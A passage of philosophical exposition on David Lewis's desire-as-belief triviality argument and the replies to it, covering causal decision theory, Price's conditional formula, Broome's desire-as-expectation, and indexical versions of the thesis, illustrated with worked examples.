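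Their example is a decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump. She will prefer worlds in which the standard for judging athletes favours jumpers. If she then learns that she will do well in the 100 metres, she may prefer the opposite. Her evaluations, they say, depend on what she believes about her own performances.

Lewis could accept everything in this story. Her preference between ways of measuring athletes changes because she has learned something about her running. Invariance requires only that learning A leave the desirability of A unchanged, so learning A can still change the desirability of something else. Each detailed possibility, which combines a set of performances with a way of measuring them, can keep the same value throughout.

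Aunt Agatha's case also counts against the slogan. The evidential desirability of her death is 0.75 both before and after Price learns of it, because the formula already takes the correlation into account, but his degree of belief that her death would be good rises from 0.5 to 0.75. So a correlation between A and Å is not by itself a reason to give up Invariance, and it may equally be a reason to give up the thesis.

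### Causal decision theory

Lewis measures desirability using evidential decision theory, in which the weights reflect what A is evidence for, whereas in causal decision theory they reflect what A would bring about. The standard case where the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with a second box that visibly contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if he expected you to take it alone, and has left it empty if he expected you to take both. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so evidential decision theory recommends doing that. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

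The causal measure of desirability is

U(A) = Σ P^A(w) · u(w),

where P^A(w) is your credence in w on the supposition that A were true. This differs from supposing that A is in fact true. Williams uses a familiar example. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did. But if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would probably have survived.

Lewis was a causal decision theorist about choice, but he kept the evidential formula for desire. As Hájek and Pettit explain, he wanted to measure how desirable a state of affairs is, not how wise it would be to bring it about. Newcomb's problem gives this distinction some support. If you woke up the next day with no memory of what you had chosen, and cared only about money, you would probably hope that you had taken one box. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, object to separating the two. As Williams puts their worry,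 it is odd that you could want something all things considered, have it entirely in your power, and yet be rational in bringing about the opposite.

If they are right, the causal measure U should replace V in the thesis, and Lewis's proof no longer works. In the Aunt Agatha example, her death would not cause or prevent a recession, so Price calculates U(A) using his ordinary credence of 0.5 in "no recession", and the causal desirability of her death is 0.5. That equals P(Å), his credence that her death would be good. When he learns that she has died, his credence that there is no recession rises to 0.75, and so do U(A) and P(Å). Desire and belief match before and after he learns this because U does not obey Invariance.

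The case that embarrassed the evidential thesis therefore supports the causal one. Williams shows, however, that the causal thesis fails elsewhere. Instead of having the agent learn A, he moves her from P to the credences P^A that she has on the supposition that A were true. Supposing the same thing twice has no further effect, so this leaves U(A) unchanged. If the thesis holds in both states, it follows that

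P^A(Å) = P(Å),

which is a causal counterpart of Independence. To turn this into a contradiction, Williams needs to know more about P^A, and causal decision theorists have defined it in different ways.

One definition uses a list of hypotheses K about how things depend causally on what the agent does:

P^A(X) = Σ P(K) · P(X | A & K).

If an agent is certain which hypothesis is true, the sum has only one term, and P^A(X) is just P(X | A). Causal and evidential desirability then coincide for her, so Lewis's original proof applies. This argument requires an agent who knows how everything depends on A but is still unsure whether A would be good. A person who knows exactly what would follow from hiring Meane, but not whether achievement matters more than good company, seems to be in that position.

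A second definition uses objective chances. Your credence in X on the supposition that A were true is the average of the possible chances of X given A, weighted by your credence in each. If you know the chances, the causal counterpart of Independence becomes a condition on the chances themselves:

Ch(Å | A) = Ch(Å).

If the chances could also be the ones you get by conditionalizing on "A or Å", this condition fails for the same reason as before. Williams notes that he assumes such a chance function is possible. A defender of the thesis might question this assumption, since it is not clear that propositions about what is good have chances.

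The thesis does survive on a third definition, imaging, which Joyce favours. Here P^A(X) is your credence in the counterfactual "if A were the case, X would be". Suppose Å is also a counterfactual, "if A were the case, G would be", for some proposition G about the good. Then P^A(Å) always equals P(Å), because supposing A doesn't change what would be so if A were the case, and no contradiction arises. Etlin (2008), in *Desire, belief, and conditional belief*, also argues that desires can match beliefs about goodness in causal decision theory, with those beliefs expressed by a conditional used in decision-making.

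Williams rejects imaging because he thinks following it can be dangerous. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets to play a game and one sweet if you decline. If you play, he tosses a fair coin many times, and if every toss lands heads you go to hell. On some leading theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's and Williams's own, it can be simply true that the coin would not land heads every time. Imaging then gives hell no weight, so it implies that you should play. Yet you know there is a small chance of hell. If the chance is one in a billion and hell is as bad as losing a trillion sweets, playing gains you one extra sweet but carries an expected loss equivalent to 1,000.

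Williams admits that the example depends on disputed theories of counterfactuals. But he argues that a similar case will arise whenever credence in a counterfactual differs from the expected chance, and that if the two never differ, the impossibility result returns. A defender of the causal thesis would have to accept some bad bets or explain them away.

Byrne and Hájek offer two other replies. An anti-Humean could say that Lewis refutes the thesis only for "hyper-idealised rational agents", but this concedes a lot, since the thesis is most plausible as a claim about ideally rational people. An anti-Humean could also say that decision theory cannot express anti-Humeanism.

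### Is Å a conditional in disguise?

Campbell accepts Invariance but thinks Lewis is wrong about how A relates to Å. Lewis treats them as overlapping regions, so you can shift credence between the parts of Å inside and outside A. Campbell argues that if the thesis is true, P(Å) is really a conditional credence, and no such shift is possible.

Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. Campbell takes it to be trivially true that it would be good for H to be true, and trivially false that it would be good for H to be false. The thesis then gives

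V(H) = 1 and V(¬H) = 0.

Jeffrey's formula, applied to H and ¬H, gives V(T) = P(H). Applied to A and ¬A, it gives V(T) = P(A) · V(A) + P(¬A) · V(¬A). Setting these equal,

P(H) = P(A) · V(A) + P(¬A) · V(¬A).

Now let the agent learn A. Her credence in A becomes 1, the last term drops out, and what remains is P(H | A) = V(A). By the thesis V(A) is P(Å), so

P(Å) = P(H | A).

The opening step, that H deserves the highest possible desirability, is not trivial if H means only that something good happens. H's desirability is an average over the possibilities in which H is true, and an average can reach the top of the scale only if everything in it is at the top. A world with one good lunch and endless misery would therefore have to be as desirable as any world could be. H has to mean something more like "things are good overall", and every possibility must then be either perfectly good or worthless.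 The simple thesis is crude enough to allow that. But H is already a proposition about goodness, and Bradley and List's framework has no further proposition about whether H is good, so they could not state this step.

The result that V(T) equals P(H) means that the desirability of a tautology goes up and down with your expectations. Campbell can accept this, but Bradley and Stefánsson can't, because their reason for rejecting Invariance is that V(T) is constant. An anti-Humean therefore has to choose between the two replies.

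When the agent learns A, the formula gives the desirability of A after she has learned it, so Campbell needs Invariance to equate this with V(A). He assumes Invariance openly, but he could have avoided it. If V(H) is 1 and V(¬H) is 0, every possibility with nonzero credence has a desirability of 1 if H is true there and 0 if it isn't. V(A) is then the probability of H given A.

The equation therefore follows from the thesis and the opening step. Campbell infers that Independence can never fail, because if P(Å) is already conditional on A, conditionalizing on A again changes nothing, and P(Å | A) equals P(Å) however the agent's credences change. He therefore thinks Lewis begs the question by drawing A and Å as logically independent regions.

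But the equation is only a claim that two numbers are equal, so Lewis can ask whether they stay equal. In the hiring case, your colleague's remark raised your credence in Å from 0.5 to 0.71. By Campbell's equation, P(H | A) also started at 0.5, but the remark doesn't change it or any other credence conditional on A. The equation therefore fails if Å is a proposition that can figure in your colleague's remark, and Campbell has to deny that Å is an ordinary proposition.

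### The parallel with conditionals

Campbell's equation makes Å behave just like the conditional "if A, then H", which raises a problem Lewis had met before. A popular idea, often called Stalnaker's thesis, is that your credence in "if A, then B" should be your credence in B given A. In 1976 Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, no ordinary proposition could have this property for every rational agent. Campbell raises this objection himself, with thanks to a referee.

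Lewis's proof is short enough to apply directly. Suppose that hiring Meane might turn out well or badly, so that A is compatible both with H and with ¬H. If you learned H, your credence in H given A would be 1. So by Campbell's equation, P(Å | H) is 1. If you learned ¬H, your credence in H given A would be 0, so P(Å | ¬H) is 0. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(Å) = P(Å | H) · P(H) + P(Å | ¬H) · P(¬H) = P(H).

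The same holds for every proposition that might turn out well or badly. If your credence that things are good overall is 0.6, you must want Meane hired and Neiss hired to the same degree, 0.6, so you have no reason to vote for one over the other.

Russell and Hawthorne prove the results about conditionals and desire side by side, and their proof about conditionals shows how little that result assumes. You may not know whether Andrew is at the talk or whether he is happy. If someone tells you that if he is at the talk he is happy, you still don't know whether he is happy. But if Stalnaker's thesis holds for every rational state of mind, the conditional can't be true unless he is happy. This is because learning that he isn't happy would reduce your credence that he is happy, given that he is at the talk, to zero, and by the thesis your credence in the conditional would fall to zero too.

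Campbell answers first that this would be a new argument against the desire-as-belief thesis, not the one Lewis gave. That is true, but it does little to defend the thesis. He also answers that Lewis's results on conditionals are controversial, and that he thinks the 1976 result is wrong. The results are indeed controversial, and some of the proposals in that debate could help him.

Pruss, in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality*, proves that one can extend any probability space to include a new conditional whose probability always equals the corresponding conditional probability. So an agent's credence in Å could, without contradiction, equal her credence in H given A for every A at a given time. The difficulty comes when the same propositions must still satisfy this equality after she learns something.

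Another proposal is that some conditionals are neither true nor false. Schwarz describes a three-valued view that goes back to Bruno de Finetti in 1936. On this view, "B if A" is true when A and B are both true, false when A is true and B is false, and undefined when A is false. The probability of a sentence is the probability that it is true given that it is either true or false, so the probability of "B if A" is P(B | A), as Stalnaker's thesis requires. Schwarz says this view avoids the triviality results.

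Campbell could treat Å in the same way, and his equation would hold by definition. But then, if the department hires Neiss, it is neither true nor false that hiring Meane would have been good. People who regret a decision usually think there is a truth about whether the alternative was better. Realists about value, whom Campbell hopes to protect, would be especially reluctant to give up this view.

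He could also drop Å and say that V(A) = P(H | A). Lewis discussed a thesis of this form under the name "Desire by Necessity". *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* shows that even this thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

### Can a rational agent learn just anything?

All these proofs assume that if a state of mind is rational, so is the state you reach by conditionalizing it on any proposition you give some credence. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II* (1986), Lewis defends this assumption for conditionals. He holds that we should conditionalize on new evidence when we learn it, and concludes that conditionalizing a possible belief system always yields a possible belief system.

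Williams thinks the best premise to resist is that, for every proposition, a person could learn it and nothing more. One can deny this and still accept that all learning goes by conditionalization. He doesn't find it obvious that we can receive pure information about a factual matter A while leaving our views about what is good exactly as they were. An anti-Humean may hold that rationality itself requires desire to match belief about what is good. She would then say that a change that breaks the match can't be a rational response to evidence, even if it follows the rule of conditionalization exactly.

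Similar questions arise in the debate about conditionals. In *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, Fitelson (2019) argues that Lewis's triviality results rest on too strong a view of what makes a constraint on credences a rational requirement, and that Lewis later abandoned this view in other contexts. Van Fraassen (2024) considers whether the class of reasonable probability functions must be closed under conditionalization.

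Russell and Hawthorne offer a way to defend closure without claiming that every proposition can be learned. Nobody can learn the proposition "it is raining and I will never learn that it is", because learning it would make it false. But anyone can suppose it and reason about what would follow. They therefore treat updating as supposing, which makes it much easier to accept that you can update on "A or Å". The anti-Humean may answer that the thesis is about what people want in their actual states of mind and need not hold under every supposition.

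The 1988 proof is harder to escape in this way, because it uses an ordinary rumour. When the rumour left Frederic evenly divided about whether Stanley was an orphan, his credence that the pirates' anger would be good was 0.5, but the desirability of their anger was 0.74. To restore the match by changing his beliefs, Frederic would have to raise that credence to 0.74, which he could do only by changing his mind about how likely it is that they should be angry with an orphan, or with someone who is not. A rumour about Stanley's parents gives him no reason to do either. Williams says he wants an account of how someone should update on factual information. Until the anti-Humean has an account that covers this rumour, she has identified a premise she could reject but has given little reason to reject it.

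Russell and Hawthorne consider a more radical change to updating. Their streamlined proofs assume that the order in which you learn two pieces of information doesn't matter. Some theories of language reject this assumption for sentences such as "A is better than B", which they treat as tests of your present state of mind rather than descriptions of the world. If you currently expect more from A than from B, you pass the test and your state doesn't change. Otherwise, you must reject the sentence.

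Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, with values of 5, 10 and 15. A is true only in the world worth 10, and B is true in the other two. Both have an expected value of 10, so you reject "A is better than B". Then you learn that the world worth 15 is not actual. A is still worth 10 but B is now worth 5, so you accept the sentence you had rejected. This never happens with ordinary propositions, because once you have ruled one out, further evidence cannot make you accept it.

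Russell and Hawthorne think this is the most promising option for anyone determined to keep principles like the desire-as-belief thesis in their original form. They also expect it to require giving up the standard view that sentences have truth conditions. That would be awkward for an anti-Humean who began by claiming that judgements about the good are beliefs and can be true.

Graham Oddie gives a different reason to think that beliefs about goodness do not change by conditionalization. Suppose Price is certain that his aunt's death would be good to degree 0.75, the expected value he has calculated. She then dies in a recession, and he becomes certain that her death is good to degree 0. Conditionalization cannot produce this change, because it never lowers a credence of 1. Oddie compares the case to "it is raining", which you can be sure is false on Monday and true on Tuesday without being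 wrong on either day.

In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller agrees that this change of mind is rational but thinks conditionalization is not the problem. On his view, a degree of goodness is an expectation, so it depends on what the agent believes. When Price learns about the recession, the expectation changes, and so does what his belief is about. He was right that the degree was 0.75 relative to his old evidence, and he is right that it is 0 relative to his new evidence. This explains the case without a new theory of updating, but it means "her death would be good" expresses a different proposition each time Price learns something relevant. Lewis's equation has only one proposition Å for each A, and that proposition stays the same whatever the agent believes.

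## Can the thesis be restated so that it survives?

Even if Lewis's proof fails, the simple thesis V(A) = P(Å) has trouble with an ordinary case in which nobody learns anything. Anyone attracted to the idea behind it therefore needs a different formula, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Two drowning friends

Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with two good friends, Ann and Bob, whom you care about equally. Both fall overboard and will drown unless they are rescued. Let A be that Ann survives and B that Bob survives. You are almost certain that it would be good for Ann to survive, so your credence in Å is, say, 0.99. You also find it about twice as desirable for both to survive as for Ann alone to survive. If Bob will almost certainly drown whatever happens to Ann, V(A) is close to the desirability of Ann surviving alone. By the thesis V(A) is 0.99, so V(A & B)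 should be about 1.98. But the thesis also requires V(A & B) to equal a credence, which can't be above 1.

You could avoid the contradiction by lowering your credence that Ann's survival would be good to 0.5 or less, but then you would be no more confident of it than of a fair coin landing heads. If six friends had fallen overboard and you wanted all six to survive six times as much as one, your credence that any particular rescue would be good could be no higher than 1/6. Insisting that V(A) is at most 0.5 doesn't help, because under the thesis V(A) and your credence in Å are the same number.

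A defender might instead deny that two rescues are twice as desirable as one. The ratio need not be exactly two. Saving both might be more than twice as desirable if you would feel guilty about choosing between your friends, or less if Ann and Bob hate each other. But the thesis allows only a tiny difference between one rescue and two. If you are 90% sure that it would be good for Ann to survive and 95% sure that it would be good for both to survive, you can want the double rescue only about 5% more. Most people who had just pulled Ann out of the water would still take considerable risks to reach Bob.

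Decision theorists object, more technically, that "twice as desirable" has no meaning, because the zero point on most scales of desirability is arbitrary and moving it changes the ratios. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the thesis itself fixes the scale by equating desirabilities with credences. If the deaths of both friends are at the bottom of the scale, "twice as desirable" means that you are indifferent between Ann certainly surviving alone and a coin toss that saves both friends or neither. That seems a reasonable attitude. A defender could still move the deaths of both friends up to 0.98, with one survivor at 0.99 and two at 1. The steps would then be equal, but you would have to be 98% sure that it would be good for both friends to drown.

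The example works equally well against the causal version of the thesis, since saving both friends has about twice as good an effect as saving one. The trouble comes from treating goodness as all or nothing. Russell and Hawthorne give another example, a box that probably contains a pair of socks but might contain a deadly python. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the box has a 0.95 probability of containing the socks, worth 1, and a 0.05 probability of containing the python, worth −1,000. You can be 95% sure that getting the box would be good and still be right not to want it, because its expected value is about −49.

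So goodness has to come in degrees, but that is not enough, because Lewis's 1988 argument also applies to the graded thesis if Invariance holds and the propositions about goodness stay fixed. Replacing the degrees with comparisons doesn't help either. Suppose that anyone who learns that A is better than B should want A more than B. Let A be that you will receive a million dollars and B that you will have a pleasant lunch. If you already know that both will happen, supposing either one adds nothing to what you know, so each is exactly as desirable as a tautology, and you can't want one more than the other. Russell and Hawthorne use this to prove that, if the order in which you learn things doesn't matter, the principle implies that you can't get both if the million is better than the lunch.

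### Believing that it would be good if it happened

Huw Price, who invented the case of Aunt Agatha, proposed in 1989 that desire should match a conditional credence:

V(A) = P(Å | A).

You should want A to the degree that you believe A is good on the supposition that A is true. This formula gives the right answer in the cases of Aunt Agatha, the hiring vote and the pirates, where the simple thesis failed.

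| Case | V(A) | P(Å) | P(Å given A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt Agatha's death | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Hiring Meane, before your colleague's remark | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hiring Meane, after the remark | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| The pirates' anger, with Frederic evenly divided | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

(The last row assumes that once Frederic knows whether Stanley is an orphan, the pirates' anger is no further evidence about whether Stanley deserves it.)

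The match is no accident. Suppose that A is worth 1 if it is true and good, and 0 if it is true and not good. Jeffrey's formula then gives

V(A) = P(Å | A) · 1 + P(¬Å | A) · 0 = P(Å | A).

Whatever the agent learns, both sides change together. Price's thesis therefore doesn't need Independence, and Lewis accepted that it was consistent.

The drawback of Price's formula is that some of your beliefs about the good no longer affect your desires. After your colleague's remark you are 71% sure that hiring Meane would be good, but you want Meane hired only to degree 0.5. Much of your confidence concerns the possibility that the department turned Meane down and was wrong to do so, and the formula leaves that possibility out. This makes sense if a desire for A measures how welcome the news of A would be, but it makes less sense for an anti-Humean who thinks that judging a thing good is enough to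 make a rational person want it.

Nissan-Rozen (2011), in *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, worries instead that the thesis is not distinctively anti-Humean. One can restate it without mentioning belief, as the claim that the combination of A with "A is good to degree x" has desirability x. A Humean who happens to want good things can accept this. When her beliefs change, her desires change automatically according to Jeffrey's formula, as any agent's do.

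Price's formula also has only two levels of goodness, so it fails in the case of Ann and Bob. You are almost certain that Ann's survival would be good on the supposition that she survives, so under this formula, again, nothing can be twice as desirable.

### One good for every rational agent

Lewis replied to Price in 1996. As Campbell reconstructs the reply, Price's thesis turns out on analysis to be another that Lewis called "desire by necessity":

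V(A) = P(G | A),

where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. G is the same for all rational agents.

A short derivation shows how one thesis could turn into the other. A world is a fully specified possibility. If a world settles every question, as Lewis thought, it settles whether it is itself good, so your credence that it is good, given that it is actual, must be 1 or 0. By Price's formula, the world's desirability is the same number. The desirability of A is an average over the worlds in which A is true, so if G is the set of worlds with desirability 1, the desirability of A equals the probability of G given A.

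Lewis did not try to refute desire by necessity, which he thought simple and unproblematic, but he said it was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Campbell explains this by separating two Humean claims. The first is that a person's beliefs do not determine her desires. The second is that two rational people with the same evidence and initial credences can still want different things. A moderate anti-Humean denies only the first, and still allows rational people to differ in what they ultimately value. Desire by necessity rules out those differences, because it gives every rational agent the same ultimate end.

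The formula may also dissatisfy anti-Humeans because they wanted a belief about the good to be able to produce a desire, and here the basic desire is present from the start. Substituting G for A gives V(G) = P(G | G) = 1, so every rational agent who gives G any credence must want it as much as possible, whatever else she believes. She uses her beliefs only to judge which things would make G more likely. This is very close to Hume's general appetite to good, combined with beliefs about how to satisfy it. The only un-Humean element is that every rational person must have this appetite.

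Campbell, whose defence of the simple thesis leads to a formula of the same form, answers that each agent could have a different G. Every rational agent would then have a standard of value, but no single standard would apply to all of them. He thinks Lewis intended Å to vary between agents. That reading is hard to reconcile with the statement of the thesis that Hájek and Pettit quote from Lewis, in which one function assigns each A its Å for every credence distribution. And if nothing restricts the choice of G, a Humean can use the formula too. If someone values every world at either 1 or 0, and G is the set of worlds she values at 1, the formula describes her even if she has no beliefs about the good.

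### Desire as expected goodness

Price's formula and desire by necessity both keep goodness at two levels. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a version with as many levels as one likes. Sort all the worlds by how good they are, and let Gi be the proposition that the actual world is good to degree i. The desire-as-expectation thesis is

V(A) = Σ i · P(Gi | A).

You should want A to the degree of goodness that you expect the world to have if A is true.

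This version can handle the case of Ann and Bob. Suppose the world is good to degree 0 if both drown, 0.5 if one survives and 1 if both survive. If you are sure that Bob will drown, the desirability of Ann's survival is 0.5 and that of both surviving is 1. You can still be certain that Ann's survival would be good to some degree, because that certainty no longer has to equal the strength of your desire. The formula also yields the right choice in the case of the box with the python.

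Bradley and Stefánsson show that the thesis is Jeffrey's formula in other words. Exactly one of the Gi is true, so Jeffrey's formula gives

V(A) = Σ P(Gi | A) · V(A & Gi).

Every world in Gi has value i, so any average of these worlds' values is also i. V(A & Gi) is therefore i, and Broome's formula follows.

Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept desire-as-expectation, and that neither has to accept desire-as-belief. In his view, the Humean thinks that what makes one world better than another ultimately depends on what people desire, and the anti-Humean denies this. Desire-as-expectation is neutral on that question, so it can't support either side. Nissan-Rozen points out that desire-as-expectation can also be stated without mentioning belief, as the claim that A together with Gi always has desirability i. An anti-Humean has to add that something other than desire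 determines which worlds belong to which Gi.

If there are only two levels of goodness, 0 and 1, Broome's formula becomes V(A) = P(G | A), which is desire by necessity. Broome resists calling P(G | A) the agent's credence that A is good, because Lewis's results about conditionals imply that no fixed proposition has a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. Nissan-Rozen finds it hard to believe that the possibility of anti-Humeanism depends on the logic of "if". But Broome's thesis doesn't need a proposition that A is good. The agent's opinions about how good the world would be given A are already opinions about value, even if they don't amount to belief in a single proposition.

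#### Invariance comes back

When an agent learns A, conditionalization doesn't change any P(Gi | A). If the Gi also stay the same, Broome's formula implies that the desirability of A doesn't change, which is Invariance. Lewis could accept this because he held the values of worlds fixed and let the desirability of a tautology, V(T), vary, but Bradley and Stefánsson can't, because they hold V(T) constant, so the desirability of A must equal V(T) once the agent is certain of A. On their reading, Jeffrey's theory seems to imply both that Broome's formula is true and that it fails as soon as someone learns A.

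Their solution is to let the contents of the Gi change. They define Gi(V) as the set of worlds that have desirability i on the agent's present scale, so the thesis becomes

V(A) = Σ i · P(Gi(V) | A).

In the hiring case, once you learn that the department has hired Meane, you have to lower the value of both outcomes by 0.024 to keep V(T) at 0.596. Meane with important work drops from 0.9 to 0.876, and Meane without it from 0.2 to 0.176. The worlds in which Meane does important work move from G0.9 to G0.876. Your credence in each world, given the hire, is the same as before, but the average value drops from 0.62 to 0.6 × 0.876 + 0.4 × 0.176 = 0.596.

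In another of Bradley and Stefánsson's examples, you think it would be very bad if the Liberal Democrats won the next British election, but then you hear their leader set out the party's policies and decide that it wouldn't be so bad. Bradley and Stefánsson describe this as the victory moving to a better place among the Gi. But this change of mind doesn't require any world to move. You have become more confident that, if the party wins, the actual world is one of the better ones in which it wins, and fixed Gi can represent that. The contents of the Gi have to shift only because of the decision to keep V(T) constant.

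The repair works, but it makes the thesis very weak. The agent's own desirabilities now define the levels of goodness, so the formula holds for anyone who obeys Jeffrey's theory. Someone who wanted as much suffering as possible, and so ranked the worst worlds highest, would satisfy it. Bradley and Stefánsson regard it as an advantage that decision theory entails the thesis and that people with very different views of value can accept it. An anti-Humean has to add something like their earlier suggestion that the ranking of worlds is objective. An objective ranking would rule out the lover of suffering, but decision theory does not provide one.

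Bradley and Stefánsson use the same device to rescue a graded version of the original thesis:

V(A) = Σ i · P(Åi),

where Åi is the proposition that A is good to degree i. If the content of Åi shifts along with that of Gi(V), the probability of Åi can always equal the probability of Gi(V) given A. Lewis's results about conditionals do not prevent this, because they assume that learning one proposition never changes the content of another. So desire can equal expected goodness in the form of a belief about A, provided that what the agent believes when she thinks "A is good to degree i" changes as she learns.

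#### Nissan-Rozen's result

Nissan-Rozen later proved a result against the whole family. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* treats desire by necessity and desire-as-expectation as one thesis, so outside trivial cases Broome's version also conflicts with the three other reasonable conditions. The formula alone cannot be responsible for the conflict, because it follows from Jeffrey's formula for anyone who gives each world a value, and such a person can be uncertain about many things. A defender of Broome could therefore keep the formula and reject one of the added conditions, but would have to explain what is wrong with a condition that looks reasonable.

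In the earlier thesis, Nissan-Rozen doubts that people have access to exact degrees of goodness. Most people judge that saving a life is better than slightly improving someone's wellbeing, but find it very hard to say how much better. One example is a series of seven education programmes. The first sends 400 children to school, and 390 of them can expect to go on to university. The next sends 415 to school and 335 to university, and so on, until the last sends 500 to school and none to university. When people compare neighbouring programmes, they may ignore the small difference in schooling and prefer the one with more university places. When they compare the first programme with the last, the difference in schooling is large, and they may prefer the last. Their preferences are then circular. Psychologists have found this pattern in choices of this kind, and no assignment of degrees of goodness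 fits it.

Nissan-Rozen therefore tries to build a theory using only credences in comparisons, such as "this act is morally better than that one", without any degrees of value, but this leads to another triviality result. People's difficulty with degrees of value makes it less clear how an ordinary person could use Broome's formula to correct her desires, though it doesn't refute his thesis, which is about ideally rational agents.

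### Letting "good" depend on the agent

Before Bradley and Stefánsson, Hájek and Pettit had already let the content of claims about goodness shift, by proposing an indexical version of the simple thesis. An indexical word, such as "I" or "here", picks out different things depending on who uses it and where. Lewis's thesis requires a single proposition Å for each A, which has to match the desires of every rational agent in every state of mind. The indexical thesis requires only that for every rational state of mind and every A, there is some proposition Å such that V(A) = P(Å), so Å can differ between states of mind. When the agent learns something, her old Å may no longer match her desire, but a new one can take its place.

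In the hiring case, three possibilities remain after your colleague's remark, with credences of 0.286, 0.286 and 0.429. You want Meane hired to degree 0.5, but no combination of those possibilities has a credence of 0.5. Hájek and Pettit warn that an agent with only finitely many degrees of belief may have desires that fall between them. If someone is also about to toss a fair coin, "The coin will land heads" has a credence of 0.5, so it can serve as Å.

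But nobody would say that this proposition about a coin means that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis made essentially this complaint when he called the indexical version "too easy". Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy victory is still a victory. They also give a better reply, listing existing ethical theories that explain why Å would change with the agent's state of mind.

One example is the theory that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, on which someone who says "hiring Meane would be good" expresses the belief that she herself approves of hiring Meane. The sentence's content changes with the speaker, and its truth depends on the speaker's attitudes. Another example is found in consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one that best promotes the good. Consequentialists often say that the right option for a person is the one with the highest expected goodness according to her own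 credences. If so, "voting for Meane is right" is partly about the voter's state of mind, and learning something new can change what it means for her. Hájek and Pettit argue that the same is true of many non-consequentialist theories. Someone who thinks that what matters is to avoid harming others herself, whatever the overall results, still has to judge how likely each option is to harm someone.

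The obvious objection is that people would no longer disagree. If you say that hiring Meane would be good and a colleague says it wouldn't, you report your approval and your colleague reports disapproval, and both reports can be true. The same problem arises when you change your mind. If you approved last week and disapprove today, you were right both times, so you can't say you used to be mistaken. Lewis had raised this difficulty for the idea that the content of a conditional depends on the speaker's credences.

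Hájek and Pettit answer that speakers may assume their minds work alike. If two similar people have different attitudes to the same thing, one of them probably lacks information or has reasoned badly, so they have something to discuss. The answer is strongest for claims about what is right. If you and your colleague value the same outcomes but expect different results from hiring Meane, each of you may know something the other doesn't. The answer is weaker for basic values. When two people think their minds work differently, as people in deep moral disputes often do, the assumption fails and they have nothing left to disagree about. Even when the assumption holds, it explains why they should keep talking but doesn't show that one of them has to be wrong.

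The indexical version also needs degrees of goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it has only two levels, so it fails in the Ann and Bob case. If subjectivism is true, for instance, you can be equally certain that you approve of Ann surviving and of both surviving, while wanting one outcome much more than the other. The consequentialist reading of "right" has a similar problem. If you know your own credences, you can work out that hiring Meane has an expected value of 0.62 and hiring Neiss one of 0.58. You will then be certain that voting for Meane is right and voting for Neiss is not. Your desires should therefore be 1 and 0, although you think the two options are almost equally good.

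An agent might avoid such certainty by not knowing her own state of mind, but Russell and Hawthorne show that this causes trouble even for a graded version. Suppose you are looking at a painting that is either a real Rembrandt, in which case the world is worth 15 to you, or an excellent forgery, in which case it is worth 5. If it were real, you would be able to rule out a forgery. In fact it is forged, but you can't tell, so you regard the two possibilities as equally likely and your expected value is 10. If you then learn that your expected value is 10, you can infer that the painting is forged, because the figure would have been 15 had it been real. Your expected value therefore drops to 5. Russell and Hawthorne add that even without such cases, it is not obvious why learning how much you valued something a moment ago should oblige you to value it that much now.

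### Goodness that does not depend on probability

Ruth Weintraub and Steven Daskal object to Lewis's starting formula, V(A) = P(Å). They think no sensible anti-Humean would accept it, so refuting it does not harm anti-Humeanism. According to Nissan-Rozen, their reasoning is that Jeffrey's desirability depends on how probable a thing is, whereas people think its moral value does not. Piller's reasoning is similar.

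Nissan-Rozen illustrates the dependence with the two-level version of Broome's formula, which one can rewrite as

V(A) = P(G | A) = P(A | G) · P(G) / P(A).

If P(A | G) and P(G) stay the same while A becomes more likely, A becomes less desirable. Let P(G) be 0.5 and P(A | G) be 0.4. When P(A) rises from 0.4 to 0.6, V(A) falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. All the extra credence in A has gone to worlds that are not good, so A has become worse news in the ordinary sense. This makes it a poor example of something losing value merely by becoming likely. That complaint is stronger against the scale on which V(T) stays constant, because on that scale the existence of a malaria cure is no more desirable than a tautology once we are certain of it.

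Daskal instead connects beliefs about the good with absolute value, which does not depend on probability in this way, and he argues that Lewis's kind of argument no longer applies. Whether it applies depends on how one makes the connection. If absolute value has to equal the agent's credence in Å, and learning A never changes absolute value, then Å is independent of A and Lewis's proof works as before. Nissan-Rozen notes that the last step, from independence onward, does not use Jeffrey's formula, so any view that implies P(Å) = P(Å | A) has the same problem.

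An anti-Humean can avoid this by distinguishing how good a thing is from how good the agent expects it to be. When Price hears of Aunt Agatha's death, his estimate of how good it is for him rises, although how good it is hasn't changed. A desire that follows the estimate will match P(Å) throughout. But such a desire is no longer the quantity that Jeffrey's formula measures, and the view comes close to the causal version of the thesis, with the difficulties that Williams found there.

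Several of Lewis's critics have made the related suggestion that the thesis works in the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which keeps acts separate from the states of the world about which an agent is uncertain. Nissan-Rozen gives a simple example with two acts and four states. Here the acts are hiring Meane and hiring Neiss, and the credences are invented.

| | Both would be good (0.30) | Only Meane would be good (0.32) | Only Neiss would be good (0.28) | Neither would be good (0.10) |
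|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire Meane | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hire Neiss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The expected value of hiring Meane is 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62, which is also your credence that hiring Meane would be good. For Neiss both numbers are 0.58. The two numbers stay equal for each candidate however your credences change. Your colleague's remark can't make them differ, because in Savage's theory you have no credence that the department has hired Meane, so you can't learn that it either has hired Meane or should have.

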